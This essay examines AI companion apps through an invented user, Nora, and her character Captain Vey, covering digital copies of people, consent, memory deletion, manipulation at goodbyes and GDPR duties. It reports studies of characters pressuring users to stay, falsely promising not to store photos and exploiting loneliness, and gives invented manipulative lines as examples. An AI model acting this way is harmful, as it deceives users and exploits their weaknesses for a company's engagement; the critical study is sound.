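Sometimes the inaccuracy is deliberate. Hatherley and colleagues describe a copy of an abusive parent that leaves out the parent's hostile language to help the patient forgive. Such a copy misrepresents the parent even if the parent agreed to it. Hatherley and colleagues compare the copy to theater, where actors take liberties with the dead people they portray and nobody expects perfect accuracy. The comparison works well for a few sessions with a therapist who can remind the patient that the copy is a performance, but less well for a companion who is available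 every night, because a play ends and most of its audience never knew the person portrayed.

Users may even prefer an inaccurate copy of themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Beyond Authenticity*, built a talking avatar of the lead author to explore how a copy might stand in for someone who lives far from their family. Five members of the research team who also live far from their families each spent about 30 minutes talking with it and being interviewed. One wanted such a copy to "report good news and hide bad news" so that parents wouldn't worry, and several preferred an idealized version of themselves to an accurate one. But participants were uneasy when the avatar made up replies. One complained of it "saying things I wouldn't say", and participants felt that others would still hold the real person responsible for what it said.

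The trial involved only the researchers, and none of them had to rely on what the avatar said. It can't show how a mother would feel on learning that her son had sounded cheerful for months because a copy was answering her calls. Some participants considered hiding that the avatar was a copy, in which case the mother would be taking part without having agreed to.

She would learn from an "AI-generated" label that her son hadn't spoken the words, but not whether he had ever said anything like them. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear label at 34 of the 93 services, while 44 gave little information about how the output related to the person's real words. They suggest that a less fluent copy can be easier to check. Dadbot sometimes failed to answer, which showed where the father's material ran out, while a modern model would fill the gap with a plausible answer.

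A developer could hold back some of Beth's messages and test whether the copy writes similar ones. This would measure how well the copy imitates her style, but couldn't show whether she has forgiven Nora. Only Beth knows that, so checking the copy properly would require asking her.

### Rules for a copy of Beth

Each rule below partly protects Beth but takes something from Nora. The comparison is hypothetical and based on how the rules work.

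| Rule | What it does for Beth | What Nora loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Beth first, let her try the copy, and delete it if she changes her mind | She controls it and can correct it | The copy, if Beth refuses or doesn't answer |
| Use only sentences that Beth wrote or recorded | The copy invents nothing in her name | Answers to anything new |
| Play an invented sister with a different name and history | Strangers can't identify her | The feeling of talking to Beth |
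| Delete the copy after one session | No lasting record builds up | A continuing relationship with it |

The second rule protects people less than it appears to, because the app could reuse an apology Beth wrote two years ago as her answer to this month's quarrel. To prevent this, the app would need to show the date and the original exchange with every reply. The rule suits the dead better than the living, because the dead can no longer object to words invented for them, and a family may value a real recording more than a fluent imitation.

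The default should be to ask a living person's permission whenever the app uses private messages to imitate them or keeps the imitation for later. If asking is impossible or dangerous, a single session with an invented character, such as a made-up sister, is enough to practice a difficult conversation.

Vey could also help Nora without a copy of Beth. He could use the empty-chair exercise from therapy, asking Nora what she wants to say to Beth and then asking her to answer as Beth would. Nora's guesses might be no better than a model's, but she would know they were her own.

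## Asking users for consent and letting them delete

Unlike Beth, Nora pressed "I agree" when she installed the app. She began by asking Captain Vey about tides, and weeks later she told him that she was thinking of leaving her husband. Whether her agreement covers this depends on what she understood when she gave it. She would have needed answers to at least five questions. The answers below are invented.

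| Question | An answer Nora could use |
|---|---|
| What does the app store? | Everything you type, plus short notes that software writes about you |
| What does it infer? | Guesses, such as that you are lonely in the evenings |
| Who can read it? | Anyone using your account, and sometimes our staff |
| How long does it last? | Notes last until you delete them, and conversations that staff have reviewed last three years |
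| What does deletion remove? | The note and the chat, but not a copy that staff have reviewed |

Users of the big general chatbots have to piece such answers together. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies trained models on consumers' chats by default and reserved the right to have people read some of those chats. Only Google plainly warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google could keep reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals.

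Nora would also need to know what the company does with her words. On at least two of the services, rating a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down let the company train on that conversation even if the user had refused. In OpenAI's US advertising test, the default settings let ChatGPT use past chats and memories to choose ads, although advertisers did not receive those chats or memories.

### What users understand

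Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. Taheri and colleagues found similar gaps when they interviewed disabled adults. One participant learned during the interview that assistants keep memories at all, and another said they never really noticed when ChatGPT saved something.

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, mostly Replika, in February and March 2025. Participants generally felt in control of what they typed but much less in control of what happened to it afterwards. One was sure that there must be a delete button and that the company kept a copy anyway. That suspicion is reasonable, but a user who has it still doesn't know which copy is kept or for how long.

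Users probably know least about what a companion infers about them. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted a companion recalling what they had chosen to tell it, but considered it invasive if the companion inferred or looked up new facts by itself. A consent screen that mentions only "information you provide" therefore omits what users are most likely to object to. Feng and colleagues note that companions don't necessarily show users how they correct, replace or remove memories, so a user who corrects an inference may not see the result.

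### Fear of the family and fear of the company

Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI characters. They recruited participants between April and July 2025, mostly through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese network RedNote, and examined the 14 services these people used. Eleven participants feared that others would see their conversations, especially friends, family or colleagues. Seven worried about surveillance by the company or what it did with their data. One woman had bought engraved rings for a wedding with her AI partner and was afraid to wear them around her husband.

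Chiu and Foote distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns other individuals, from vertical privacy, which concerns institutions. On social media a user can trust a friend and distrust the platform, but a companion is both friend and platform, because the company runs the character. Chiu and Foote's participants mostly trusted the character but had doubts about the company. One Replika user was too confident in seeing "no risk at all" of the character telling anybody, since a companion will talk to whoever is holding the phone.

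The two fears call for different protections. A passcode on the app would keep Nora's husband out, and strict limits on staff access would reduce what the company's staff can read, but neither would do the other's job. Many users protect themselves by giving false names or withholding photos, and some of Ma and colleagues' participants also used pseudonyms for friends and relatives. These measures help against strangers who get hold of the records but would do little to protect Nora from her husband.

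One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study wanted ChatGPT to remember everything, provided nobody else could open the account. Nora may well feel the same. If so, a consent form that covers only the company's use of her data doesn't address her greatest fear, which is that someone else will open her account and read it.

### What it means to be forgotten

Many users would rather have a company keep their conversations than lose them. Several of Chiu and Foote's participants worried more about the platform losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. Eleven of the 17 participants in Ma and colleagues' study stressed preserving the memory of the relationship when it ended or when they imagined it ending. Many saved screenshots or exported whole chat histories. One man had moved his AI partner to another service but kept the old data because it felt like "part of her".

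Danisan's master's thesis, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026), looks at smaller losses through interviews with eight ChatGPT users and four Character.AI users in July and August 2025. Ten described feeling annoyed or frustrated when the chatbot forgot something. Six reacted more strongly when it forgot something personal, using words such as "hurt", "sad" and "disappointed". One compared it to "my sister forgetting it's my birthday". Participants often corrected the chatbot or told it again.

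Danisan recruited people who remembered such a failure, so the thesis can't show how often forgetting hurts users, but it does show that deleting more is not always kinder. Suppose Nora tells Vey about her marriage and the app deletes what she said to protect her. The next evening, Vey asks what she and her husband are planning for their anniversary. Nora needs to know beforehand if the app is going to forget what she tells it.

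Discovering what a companion has remembered can be just as painful. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) includes a Reddit post by a user who found that a companion had saved notes about their social anxiety and a traumatic experience. The user told the character it would be better to delete everything, got little sympathy, and permanently deleted the account.

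### Why one agreement cannot cover months of talk

All 17 participants in Ma and colleagues' study said they shared more as they grew closer to the character. The woman with the rings first asked ChatGPT for workout advice and later talked about her unhappy marriage. She didn't know when she signed up that she would have that conversation, so nobody could have described it to her on the sign-up screen. In terms of contextual integrity, she was sharing a new type of information under the conditions she had already accepted.

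Azam and colleagues found that users complained about different things at different stages of use. They searched 79 Reddit communities for words such as "privacy", "memory" and "delete account" and collected 2,909 posts from November 2024 to November 2025. New users objected to uploading identity documents or face scans just to talk to an invented character. Established users compared their chats to a diary and were confused by privacy icons that didn't seem to match the policy. People trying to leave complained that deletion was incomplete. One user had cleared and archived a chat, but the character still sent messages on most days.

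The search terms selected posts by people with a privacy concern, so the posts can't show how common these complaints are. Because the posts come from many people at different stages, not from one group followed over time, the interviews are better evidence that individuals disclose more as months pass. Azam and colleagues recommend giving users privacy information at each stage. They base this on earlier research into privacy notices and did not test it on companion apps.

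If the app waits six months to ask, Nora will know far better what she is agreeing to, but she may lose Vey if she refuses. One of Ma and colleagues' participants believed that talking to her AI partner meant having no privacy, and said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day." An app can make refusal easier by keeping each request small. Nora should be able to refuse to let it store one sentence and find Vey otherwise unchanged.

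Permission to store a fact also doesn't settle how the character may use it. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) distinguish permission to retain information from permission to use it in a particular situation and permission to mention it. They interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One user's companion correctly remembered that she had been in a low mood, but brought it up at a bad moment, asking if she was okay two days later while she was happily singing karaoke. Nora might want Vey to remember her doubts and so avoid suggesting a romantic weekend, but never to bring them up himself.

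Guo and colleagues turned this into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before replying, the model checks whether a memory is still valid, permitted, useful, justified at that moment and limited to what the reply needs. It then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. Vey could ask without revealing the memory: "You told me something a while back that bears on this. Shall I bring it up?"

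The researchers compared replies written with and without these instructions in 80 scenarios on five models. Two judge models preferred Reconsider by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost). The advantage was clear for three of the five models but not for the GPT and Claude models. No companion users judged the replies, so it is still unknown whether people like being asked.

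### When the character promises secrecy

A user may ask the character what happens to the things she shares. One participant in Ma and colleagues' study told her AI partner that she wanted to send him a photo but was worried about privacy. He replied, "You don't need to worry, I won't store it," and she sent a picture of herself in a new dress.

The model could not guarantee that. It produces the reply that fits the conversation, and a loving partner would reassure her. The company's software and policy determine what happens to the photo, and the model may have no information about either. Azam and colleagues cite earlier research that found contradictions between what romantic chatbots told users and what the companies' policies allowed. A character can also imply a restriction that doesn't exist. Another of Ma and colleagues' participants stopped sending pictures of his face because the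 character objected, though the service may have had no such rule.

In this invented exchange, Nora asks Vey to keep her secret and he answers, "It stays in this wheelhouse." A minute later the app stores entry 2. Vey's false statement led Nora to disclose more, and her earlier consent to the privacy policy doesn't fix that.

A developer could prevent this by detecting questions about privacy and answering them with fixed text, outside the character's voice. The developer could also put the current settings in the model's input and require it to answer from them. Vey could then say, "I'll not raise it unless you do. But the company keeps a log, and your husband can read it if he has your phone." That answer fits his character, since he is blunt about danger. But fixed text is safer, because a model can get the settings wrong even when they are in its input.

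### Seven controls on the same evening

Suppose Nora types, "I'm thinking of leaving my husband. He doesn't know." The table shows how each control would handle this, with invented details.

| Control | What happens to the sentence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before saving | The app asks, "Remember this?" | Interviewees reacted to the idea, and four of eight declined it |
| Standing rule for a topic | The app keeps the conversation out of memory because Nora chose this rule earlier | Fifteen people compared a working version with deleting afterwards |
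| Readable memory list | The app saves the sentence, and Nora can find and remove it | Already in products; all five interviewees who discussed it liked it |
| Session without memory | The app saves nothing to memory if Nora chose this mode before she began | Already in products |
| Expiry date | The app saves the sentence and removes it after, say, 30 days | One interviewee welcomed the idea |
| Full deletion | The sentence stays until Nora deletes it everywhere | Already in products; users report that it is often incomplete |
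| Sealed Mode | The app keeps the sentence in a protected area with limits on use and staff access | A proposal |

Taheri and colleagues collected the interview reactions by describing possible designs to disabled users of general assistants. One participant rejected having to make a choice for every message because nobody can know in advance when a fact will become relevant. That is a good objection to asking users whether a memory will be useful. But Nora can say immediately whether it would hurt her if her husband read the memory, so an app might do better to ask about that, and only for sensitive subjects.

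Nora doesn't have to do anything with a readable list of memories during the conversation, but it helps only if she opens it before someone else does. She would have to choose a session without memory before she started typing, when she only meant to ask about the tide.

The standing rule has the best evidence. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American users of AI assistants about times they had wanted an AI to forget something. From the 179 incidents reported, they derived 15 categories, including some that privacy laws and company policies tend to miss, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences. They then built FENCE, which lets users choose categories in advance. When a conversation touches on a chosen category, the model can still use the information in its reply, but the software keeps that conversation out of long-term memory unless the user makes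 an exception.

Fifteen people tried FENCE and ordinary deletion on the same task, in varying order. They described FENCE as easier to use and more trustworthy, and it gave them a clearer idea of what the system would remember and why. All of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something, which makes them a favorable audience. The study also didn't follow them over months of using an AI companion.

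FENCE also excludes whole conversations, which works better for separate chats with an assistant than for evenings with Vey. If Nora mentioned her marriage and Beth's ninth dry day and joked about seagulls in one evening, Vey would lose all three. A companion would need a version that filters individual memory entries, and mistakes in recognizing sensitive entries would then matter more.

### A sealed place for sensitive talk

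Christakis's proposed Sealed Mode goes further than the other controls because it also limits the company. It would be a clearly labeled part of a chatbot, initially for health and wellbeing. The company could not use these conversations for training or advertising, would keep them only briefly, and would not pick them at random for staff to read. With the user's permission, the service could keep a separate profile of details such as medications, which the user could view and delete. The profile would never affect ordinary chats.

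Unlike a temporary chat, which leaves no memory for next time, Sealed Mode would allow continuity within the mode itself. Christakis also wants technical barriers, such as encryption and processing in protected hardware, so that users don't have to rely on a promise. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing already use protected hardware for AI on a large scale, so the technology is feasible, but this doesn't show that people would understand a sealed mode or choose it at the right moment.

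One objection is that people planning crimes would use the sealed mode too. Christakis would limit the mode to its subject and keep automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm, with human review only in exceptional, recorded cases. An independent body would have to verify that the mode worked this way, since users would otherwise have only the label "sealed" to rely on.

Restricting memory to one subject doesn't suit a companion. Nora would have one Vey who knows about her marriage and another who knows the time of high tide, and neither could end an evening in the usual way. Sealed Mode also wouldn't keep anything from her husband if he could open it on her phone. For a companion, it would make more sense to apply the limits on training, advertising and staff access to the whole relationship, and put a separate lock on the most sensitive entries.

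A sensible default would let Vey use the sentence until the conversation ends but keep it out of long-term memory. The next day, as with the sentence about Beth's relapse, the app could ask Nora whether to keep this one for good, keep it for a month or delete it. If she doesn't answer, the app should delete it and tell her that Vey will no longer know it. This arrangement is untested and would disappoint users who want their companion to remember everything, so they should be able to switch it off.

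### Deleting a secret without deleting Vey

Existing services often don't let users delete some of their data without losing everything. One of Ma and colleagues' participants could clear a chat history only by deleting the character. Another still received promotional text messages from the company after deleting an account. Of the 14 services, six let users edit memories and four let them export a full chat history.

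Nora needs separate controls for deleting one memory, one conversation, Vey himself and her whole account. Before she confirms, the app should show her what each choice will change, for example: "Vey will forget that you are thinking of leaving your husband. He will still know about Beth. The original message will stay in your chat history unless you delete that too." It should also list any copies the company will keep and how long it will keep them.

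Because many users want a keepsake, the app should offer a download before it deletes a character. The download creates a new risk for Nora, since a file called "Captain Vey" on the family laptop would hold every sentence she had hidden from her husband. The app should let her remove passages before downloading and protect the file with a password.

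## Checking whether a character manipulates its user

Entry 3 in Nora's user profile records that she is lonely in the evenings. Captain Vey could use this to ask when she last saw a friend, or to keep her talking past midnight. Neither reply would leak her data, and Nora may have agreed to let the app store every word. The replies differ in what Captain Vey is trying to get her to do and who benefits.

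Manipulation moves a person toward someone else's interest by getting around her own judgment. Warmth, persuasion and agreement aren't necessarily manipulative. Vey can show warmth by asking how Beth is, and he can persuade Nora not to drive through fog by giving her reasons she can weigh. He can also agree too readily that her husband is worthless. *PersistBench* found that stored beliefs often lead models to agree when they shouldn't. Such agreement may harm Nora, but it is manipulation only if it serves to get something from her.

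### A test for a single reply

Laws against manipulation have their own definitions, but a developer needs questions that fit one reply at a time:

- **Whose interest does it serve?** The company also profits when Nora simply enjoys a conversation, so the tester should ask whether the reply would still make sense if her extra minutes earned the company nothing.
- **Does it hide its aim?** A reply does this when it gives Nora a false or incomplete reason for what it wants her to do.
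- **Does it press on a known weakness?** Mentioning a weakness isn't enough. The reply has to use it as a lever.

A reply is manipulative if it benefits someone else at Nora's expense and also exploits a weakness of hers or is worded so that its purpose is hidden. Suppose she types "Goodnight, Captain" at eleven. These replies are invented.

| Vey's reply | Interest | Hidden aim | Known weakness | Result |
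|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight. You sleep badly after Beth rings, so leave the phone in the kitchen. High water's at 6:40." | Nora's | No | Mentions one in order to help | Care |
| "Before you go, there's a thing about that ferry I never told a soul." | The company's | Yes, the secret is there to keep her | No, only ordinary curiosity | Manipulation |
| "Already? It's a quiet house once he's asleep. Who else knows what you've told me?" | The company's | Yes, it passes off pressure as concern | Yes, her loneliness and her secret | Manipulation through memory |

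A ban on mentioning sensitive facts would wrongly block the reply about Beth and wrongly allow the one about the ferry.

The hidden aim is the hardest part to judge, because a model need not intend anything. A reply may serve the company because of the model's training, its instructions or chance. A reviewer can add the real purpose to the reply and see whether it still works. The story about the ferry would be spoiled if the character added, "I'm saying this so you'll stay ten more minutes." The advice about the phone would still work with "I'm saying this so you'll sleep" added. Advertising offers a parallel. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research in which users often missed personalized ads in a chatbot's replies and trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

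### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A goodbye is a good moment to test because the user has just said she wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper from August 2025, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six popular apps at this point. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them.

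| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish was the only app without paid extras, which fits the idea that apps manipulate users to make money. But Chai carried ads and sold extras too, and its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, so the business model can't be the whole explanation.

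The choice of characters may also matter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports an "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend" among the popular results on Character.AI. If such a character refuses to let the user leave, he is following his profile, and the user may have chosen him for that reason. The researchers did not separate these cases from others. Vey's profile makes him patient and dry, so it would not explain such a refusal.

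De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, received either a neutral reply or one of the five tactics, and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

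| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the character | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
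| Acts as if the user may not leave | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | None | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

The paper reports that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure compares 3.60 messages with 0.23, and the difference in time was only 82 seconds. Many of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave. In the continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as they might with a person. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after a hint, and anger helped explain some of the extra messages, but enjoyment explained neither. A company that treats every message as a sign of satisfaction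 would therefore misread its data.

A check that relied on complaints and cancellations would also miss the most effective tactic. People recognized the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app because of it. Vey's unfinished story about the ferry might keep Nora up every night without making her angry, so a tester has to look for such replies directly.

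The study shows manipulation, but the tactics did not draw on memories of the user. The researchers opened new accounts or fresh conversations so that one chat would not affect the next, and the goodbye came after four exchanges. In the experiments, everyone who received a given tactic got the same sentence. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so this tactic works after very little acquaintance. That comparison can't show what a character could do after months.

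### Does knowing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

The largest experiments found that personalization made AI only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, they had also trained the model on personal data such as age, gender and party, or used such data to select its replies. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

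Other methods had larger effects. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If Vey were trying to change Nora's mind, making many confident, partly false claims would probably work better than mentioning her job.

The best-known positive result is harder to interpret. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal details, had 81.7% higher odds of increasing someone's agreement. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters in that experiment. The comparison therefore combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of having personal details.

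A control group can change a study's conclusion. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes earlier work by Lin and colleagues on political chatbots. An analysis of three experiments identified personalization as the most effective strategy, but everyone in those experiments had received personalized answers. A fourth experiment added a group that received answers without personalization, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

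Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues told 407 British participants about an invented city that needed a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget, and then an assistant argued that they had exaggerated the risk. For some participants it added analogies from their own work or hobbies, for others it added praise and emojis, and the remaining participants got both or neither. Either addition alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Using both removed this loss but made the assistant no more persuasive than using neither. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it, so the assistant influenced people even without any information about them.

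The tailored assistant told participants it was using their background to explain things, which may have put them on guard. A companion could be subtler. Accuracy also matters. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and that falsely personalized appeals did worst in both.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Nora's situation. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a questionnaire, and a third's had only the current chat. People felt closer to the model each day, to the same degree in all three groups. Memory did not increase their regret about sharing or the number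 of impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of overreliance.

There were two small signs of influence. People whose model had memory accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often than the group without personalization. Their rate of disclosing personal information also grew faster, although they did not report more intimate conversations. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so they need repeating. If the disclosure result holds up, Nora might tell Vey more because he remembers her, without noticing.

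None of these experiments told a model to use someone's loneliness against them. Akbulut and colleagues even changed their instructions after a pilot to stop the model from intensifying users' emotions. The results are good evidence that ordinary personalization adds little persuasive power over a few minutes or days. They are much less informative about Vey's question about the quiet house, which is meant to keep Nora talking rather than change her opinion, and which uses a secret she has told nobody else.

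### Messages Nora did not ask for

Vey could also put pressure on Nora by writing first. Suppose she spends three days with Beth and doesn't open the app. Feng and colleagues compared open-source companion projects and found that they handle such a gap very differently.

Miru's instructions to the model describe silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. While the app is running, it also changes its estimates of the character's and the user's moods as the absence grows. A model following Miru's instructions could treat Nora's visit to her sister as a sign that she is cooling toward Vey. Another companion, pulse, only gives the model the length of the user's absence, so that it doesn't answer an old message as if no time had passed.

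The projects also differ in what justifies a message. The assistant Sentient uses a model to decide whether a suggestion is worth sending now, and GAIA, another assistant, acts on its own only for reminders and tracked tasks. Miru can send a greeting because the user has been silent or hasn't answered an earlier message, so the relationship alone is reason enough. Feng and colleagues point out that a message sent for this reason is harder to turn down. Nora can dismiss a useless reminder, but "Thinking of you" isn't meant to be useful, and declining it may feel like rejecting Vey.

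Miru's instructions call for light contact that doesn't demand a reply, and its code checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers a message. The add-on dylan-heartbeat has a weaker safeguard. It runs the model after a period of silence and sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone, unless the model gives a specific signal for no action. What happens if Nora says no depends on the design.

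| What a refusal becomes | Project | What Nora would experience (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A pause that expires | N.E.K.O, for game invitations | Vey waits longer, then asks again |
| A lasting rule in the code | Leon, an assistant | Vey makes such suggestions less often, if the model recognized her answer as a refusal |
| An instruction to the model | GAIA | Vey stops for as long as the model obeys |
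| A note about the relationship | Miru | Vey may treat her as more distant, and she may never learn why |

The note is the most troubling outcome. Nora wanted fewer messages, but the app recorded something about how close she is to Vey, which a later reply could use to win her back. The code can't show whether this happens in practice, but a developer can avoid the risk by storing her refusal as a rule that she can see and change. Feng and colleagues also recommend that an app send nothing unless the model actively decides to.

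### Patterns that exploit relationships

Characters can pressure users at times other than greetings and goodbyes. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes designs that exploit people's impulse to form and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Older deceptive designs, such as countdown timers, exploit the fear of scarcity, while these exploit habits that normally help people get along. The paper names seven patterns.

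| Pattern | What it exploits | Vey's version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | The wish to end a quarrel or answer a false accusation | "You've another captain, haven't you?" |
| Isolating | The wish for closeness | "Beth only rings when she wants something. I'm always here." |
| Manufacturing intimacy | The habit of growing closer by sharing secrets | "I've told nobody about that ferry but you." |
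| Endless coaxing | The habit of keeping a conversation going | "Shall I tell you about the fog signals next?" |
| Soliciting care | Empathy | "The nights are long when you don't come." |
| Excessive validation | The wish to feel understood | "You were right to lie to him. You judge these things well." |
| Gaslighting | Trust in authority and in people close to us | "You're not tired, Nora. You only think you are." |

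The examples in the paper come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's trial conversations on Character.AI. One user complained that arguing with a chatbot quickly used up the free messages, after which the user had to pay. Arguments can therefore earn a company money, but this complaint doesn't show that the company planned them. Hiniker and colleagues present the list as a starting point and do not measure how common each pattern is.

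The list is also too broad to use without the three questions. Vey's sympathetic line about his first month without rum resembles manufactured intimacy because he confides something invented, but it asks Nora for nothing. An offer of another potato recipe, one of the paper's examples of coaxing, is usually harmless for the same reason. Vey's story would be manipulative if he began it whenever Nora tried to leave.

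The proposed remedies include guiding users back toward other people, never rewarding a system for engagement or attachment, and encouraging attachment only when it serves a specific goal the user has. All of these could be applied to Vey. Another suggestion, replacing a single chatbot with a changing team, could not be used here because Nora would no longer have a Captain Vey.

### Telling care from pressure

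Defenders of companion memory can reply that people who care for each other also remember weaknesses and get in touch for no practical reason. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, and one woman's account lends this reply some support. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After one of its scheduled wake-ups, her companion looked up the school's website without being asked. "I was really moved when I saw it," she said. The companion had returned to her regret but had not used it to get anything from her.

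A companion can also use memory clumsily without being manipulative. Guo and colleagues interviewed one user who wanted an iced drink to cool down, but her companion reminded her not to have anything cold. Another companion interrupted a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. Both replies put a remembered fact ahead of what the user wanted at that moment, but nobody else gained from them.

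A user's attachment alone doesn't show whether a character is manipulating them. Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users and found accounts of growing relationships, compulsive use and characters replacing people. Users might become attached because a character is good company, because it pressures them, or both.

A better test would change one memory entry and observe how the character responds when Nora's interest conflicts with the company's. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a suitable method. The researchers created Replika accounts for simulated users and built up a history of conversations before running test scenarios of up to 15 turns. A developer could give two copies of Nora the same history, except that one is lonely in the evenings and the other sees friends most nights, and then have each copy say goodnight a few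 hundred times.

If Vey uses the entry to care for her, the lonely Nora should be able to say goodnight just as easily, and he may occasionally ask who she might see at the weekend. If he uses it to pressure her, she will get more hints, pleas and reasons to stay. The developer should repeat the test with other conflicts, such as Nora cancelling her subscription, choosing an evening with Beth over one with Vey, or asking him not to write first.

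Tests with simulated users can show what Vey says, but not how it affects people. To measure those effects, a company could randomly assign consenting users to a character that remembers their troubles or to one that remembers only neutral facts. Over several months, it could compare how often users in each group stay after saying goodbye, how much time they spend with other people, and whether they are glad the next morning that they stayed. It should measure behavior as well as opinions, because *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated.

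The company's own records would show how it chooses between versions of Vey, which no conversation with Vey can reveal. If it chooses by how long users stay, it may pick a version that plays on Nora's loneliness, even though nobody asked for that. An outside reviewer should therefore see which measures the company used to choose its models and instructions, and whether it kept any version that lengthened conversations after users had said goodnight.

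## Meeting legal duties and handling the sale of a service

The company has legal duties concerning what Captain Vey remembers, even if he never leaks a fact or manipulates Nora. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers almost every memory entry. American laws on AI companions mostly concern suicide risk and telling users that the character isn't human, so what happens to stored memories depends on other laws and sometimes on a bankruptcy judge.

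Three hypothetical cases are hard to resolve under any of these laws. In the first, the app adds entry 12, "Nora is probably depressed", which is its own inference. In the second, it keeps entry 1, about Beth's drinking. In the third, Nora asks Vey for a story about a woman called Nell whose sister Bess drinks, and the app stores that too.

### What European law requires

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful grounds for using personal data. Three could suit a companion app: Nora's consent, the need to carry out a contract with her, and a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override. Contract is a natural ground for using her latest messages to write a reply, but a weaker one for keeping a sentence about her marriage for a year, because the company would have to show that the service needs to keep it.

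Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of data about health, sex life, religion and some other subjects unless an exception applies, and neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is an exception. A companion app will usually need explicit consent to use such data, and a single "I agree" button for the whole service is unlikely to provide it.

Entry 12 needs this consent too, although Nora never mentioned depression. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that the name of an official's partner was specially protected data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The company therefore can't defend entry 12 by calling it a guess.

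Nora can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15, have errors corrected under Article 16 and have data erased under Article 17, for instance after withdrawing her consent. The company normally has a month to respond. Correction works well for a factual entry such as "Beth is Nora's cousin", but Nora may be unable to disprove "probably depressed", so erasure is more useful for entries like that. The right to erasure also covers merged summaries, even if the app can no longer trace them.

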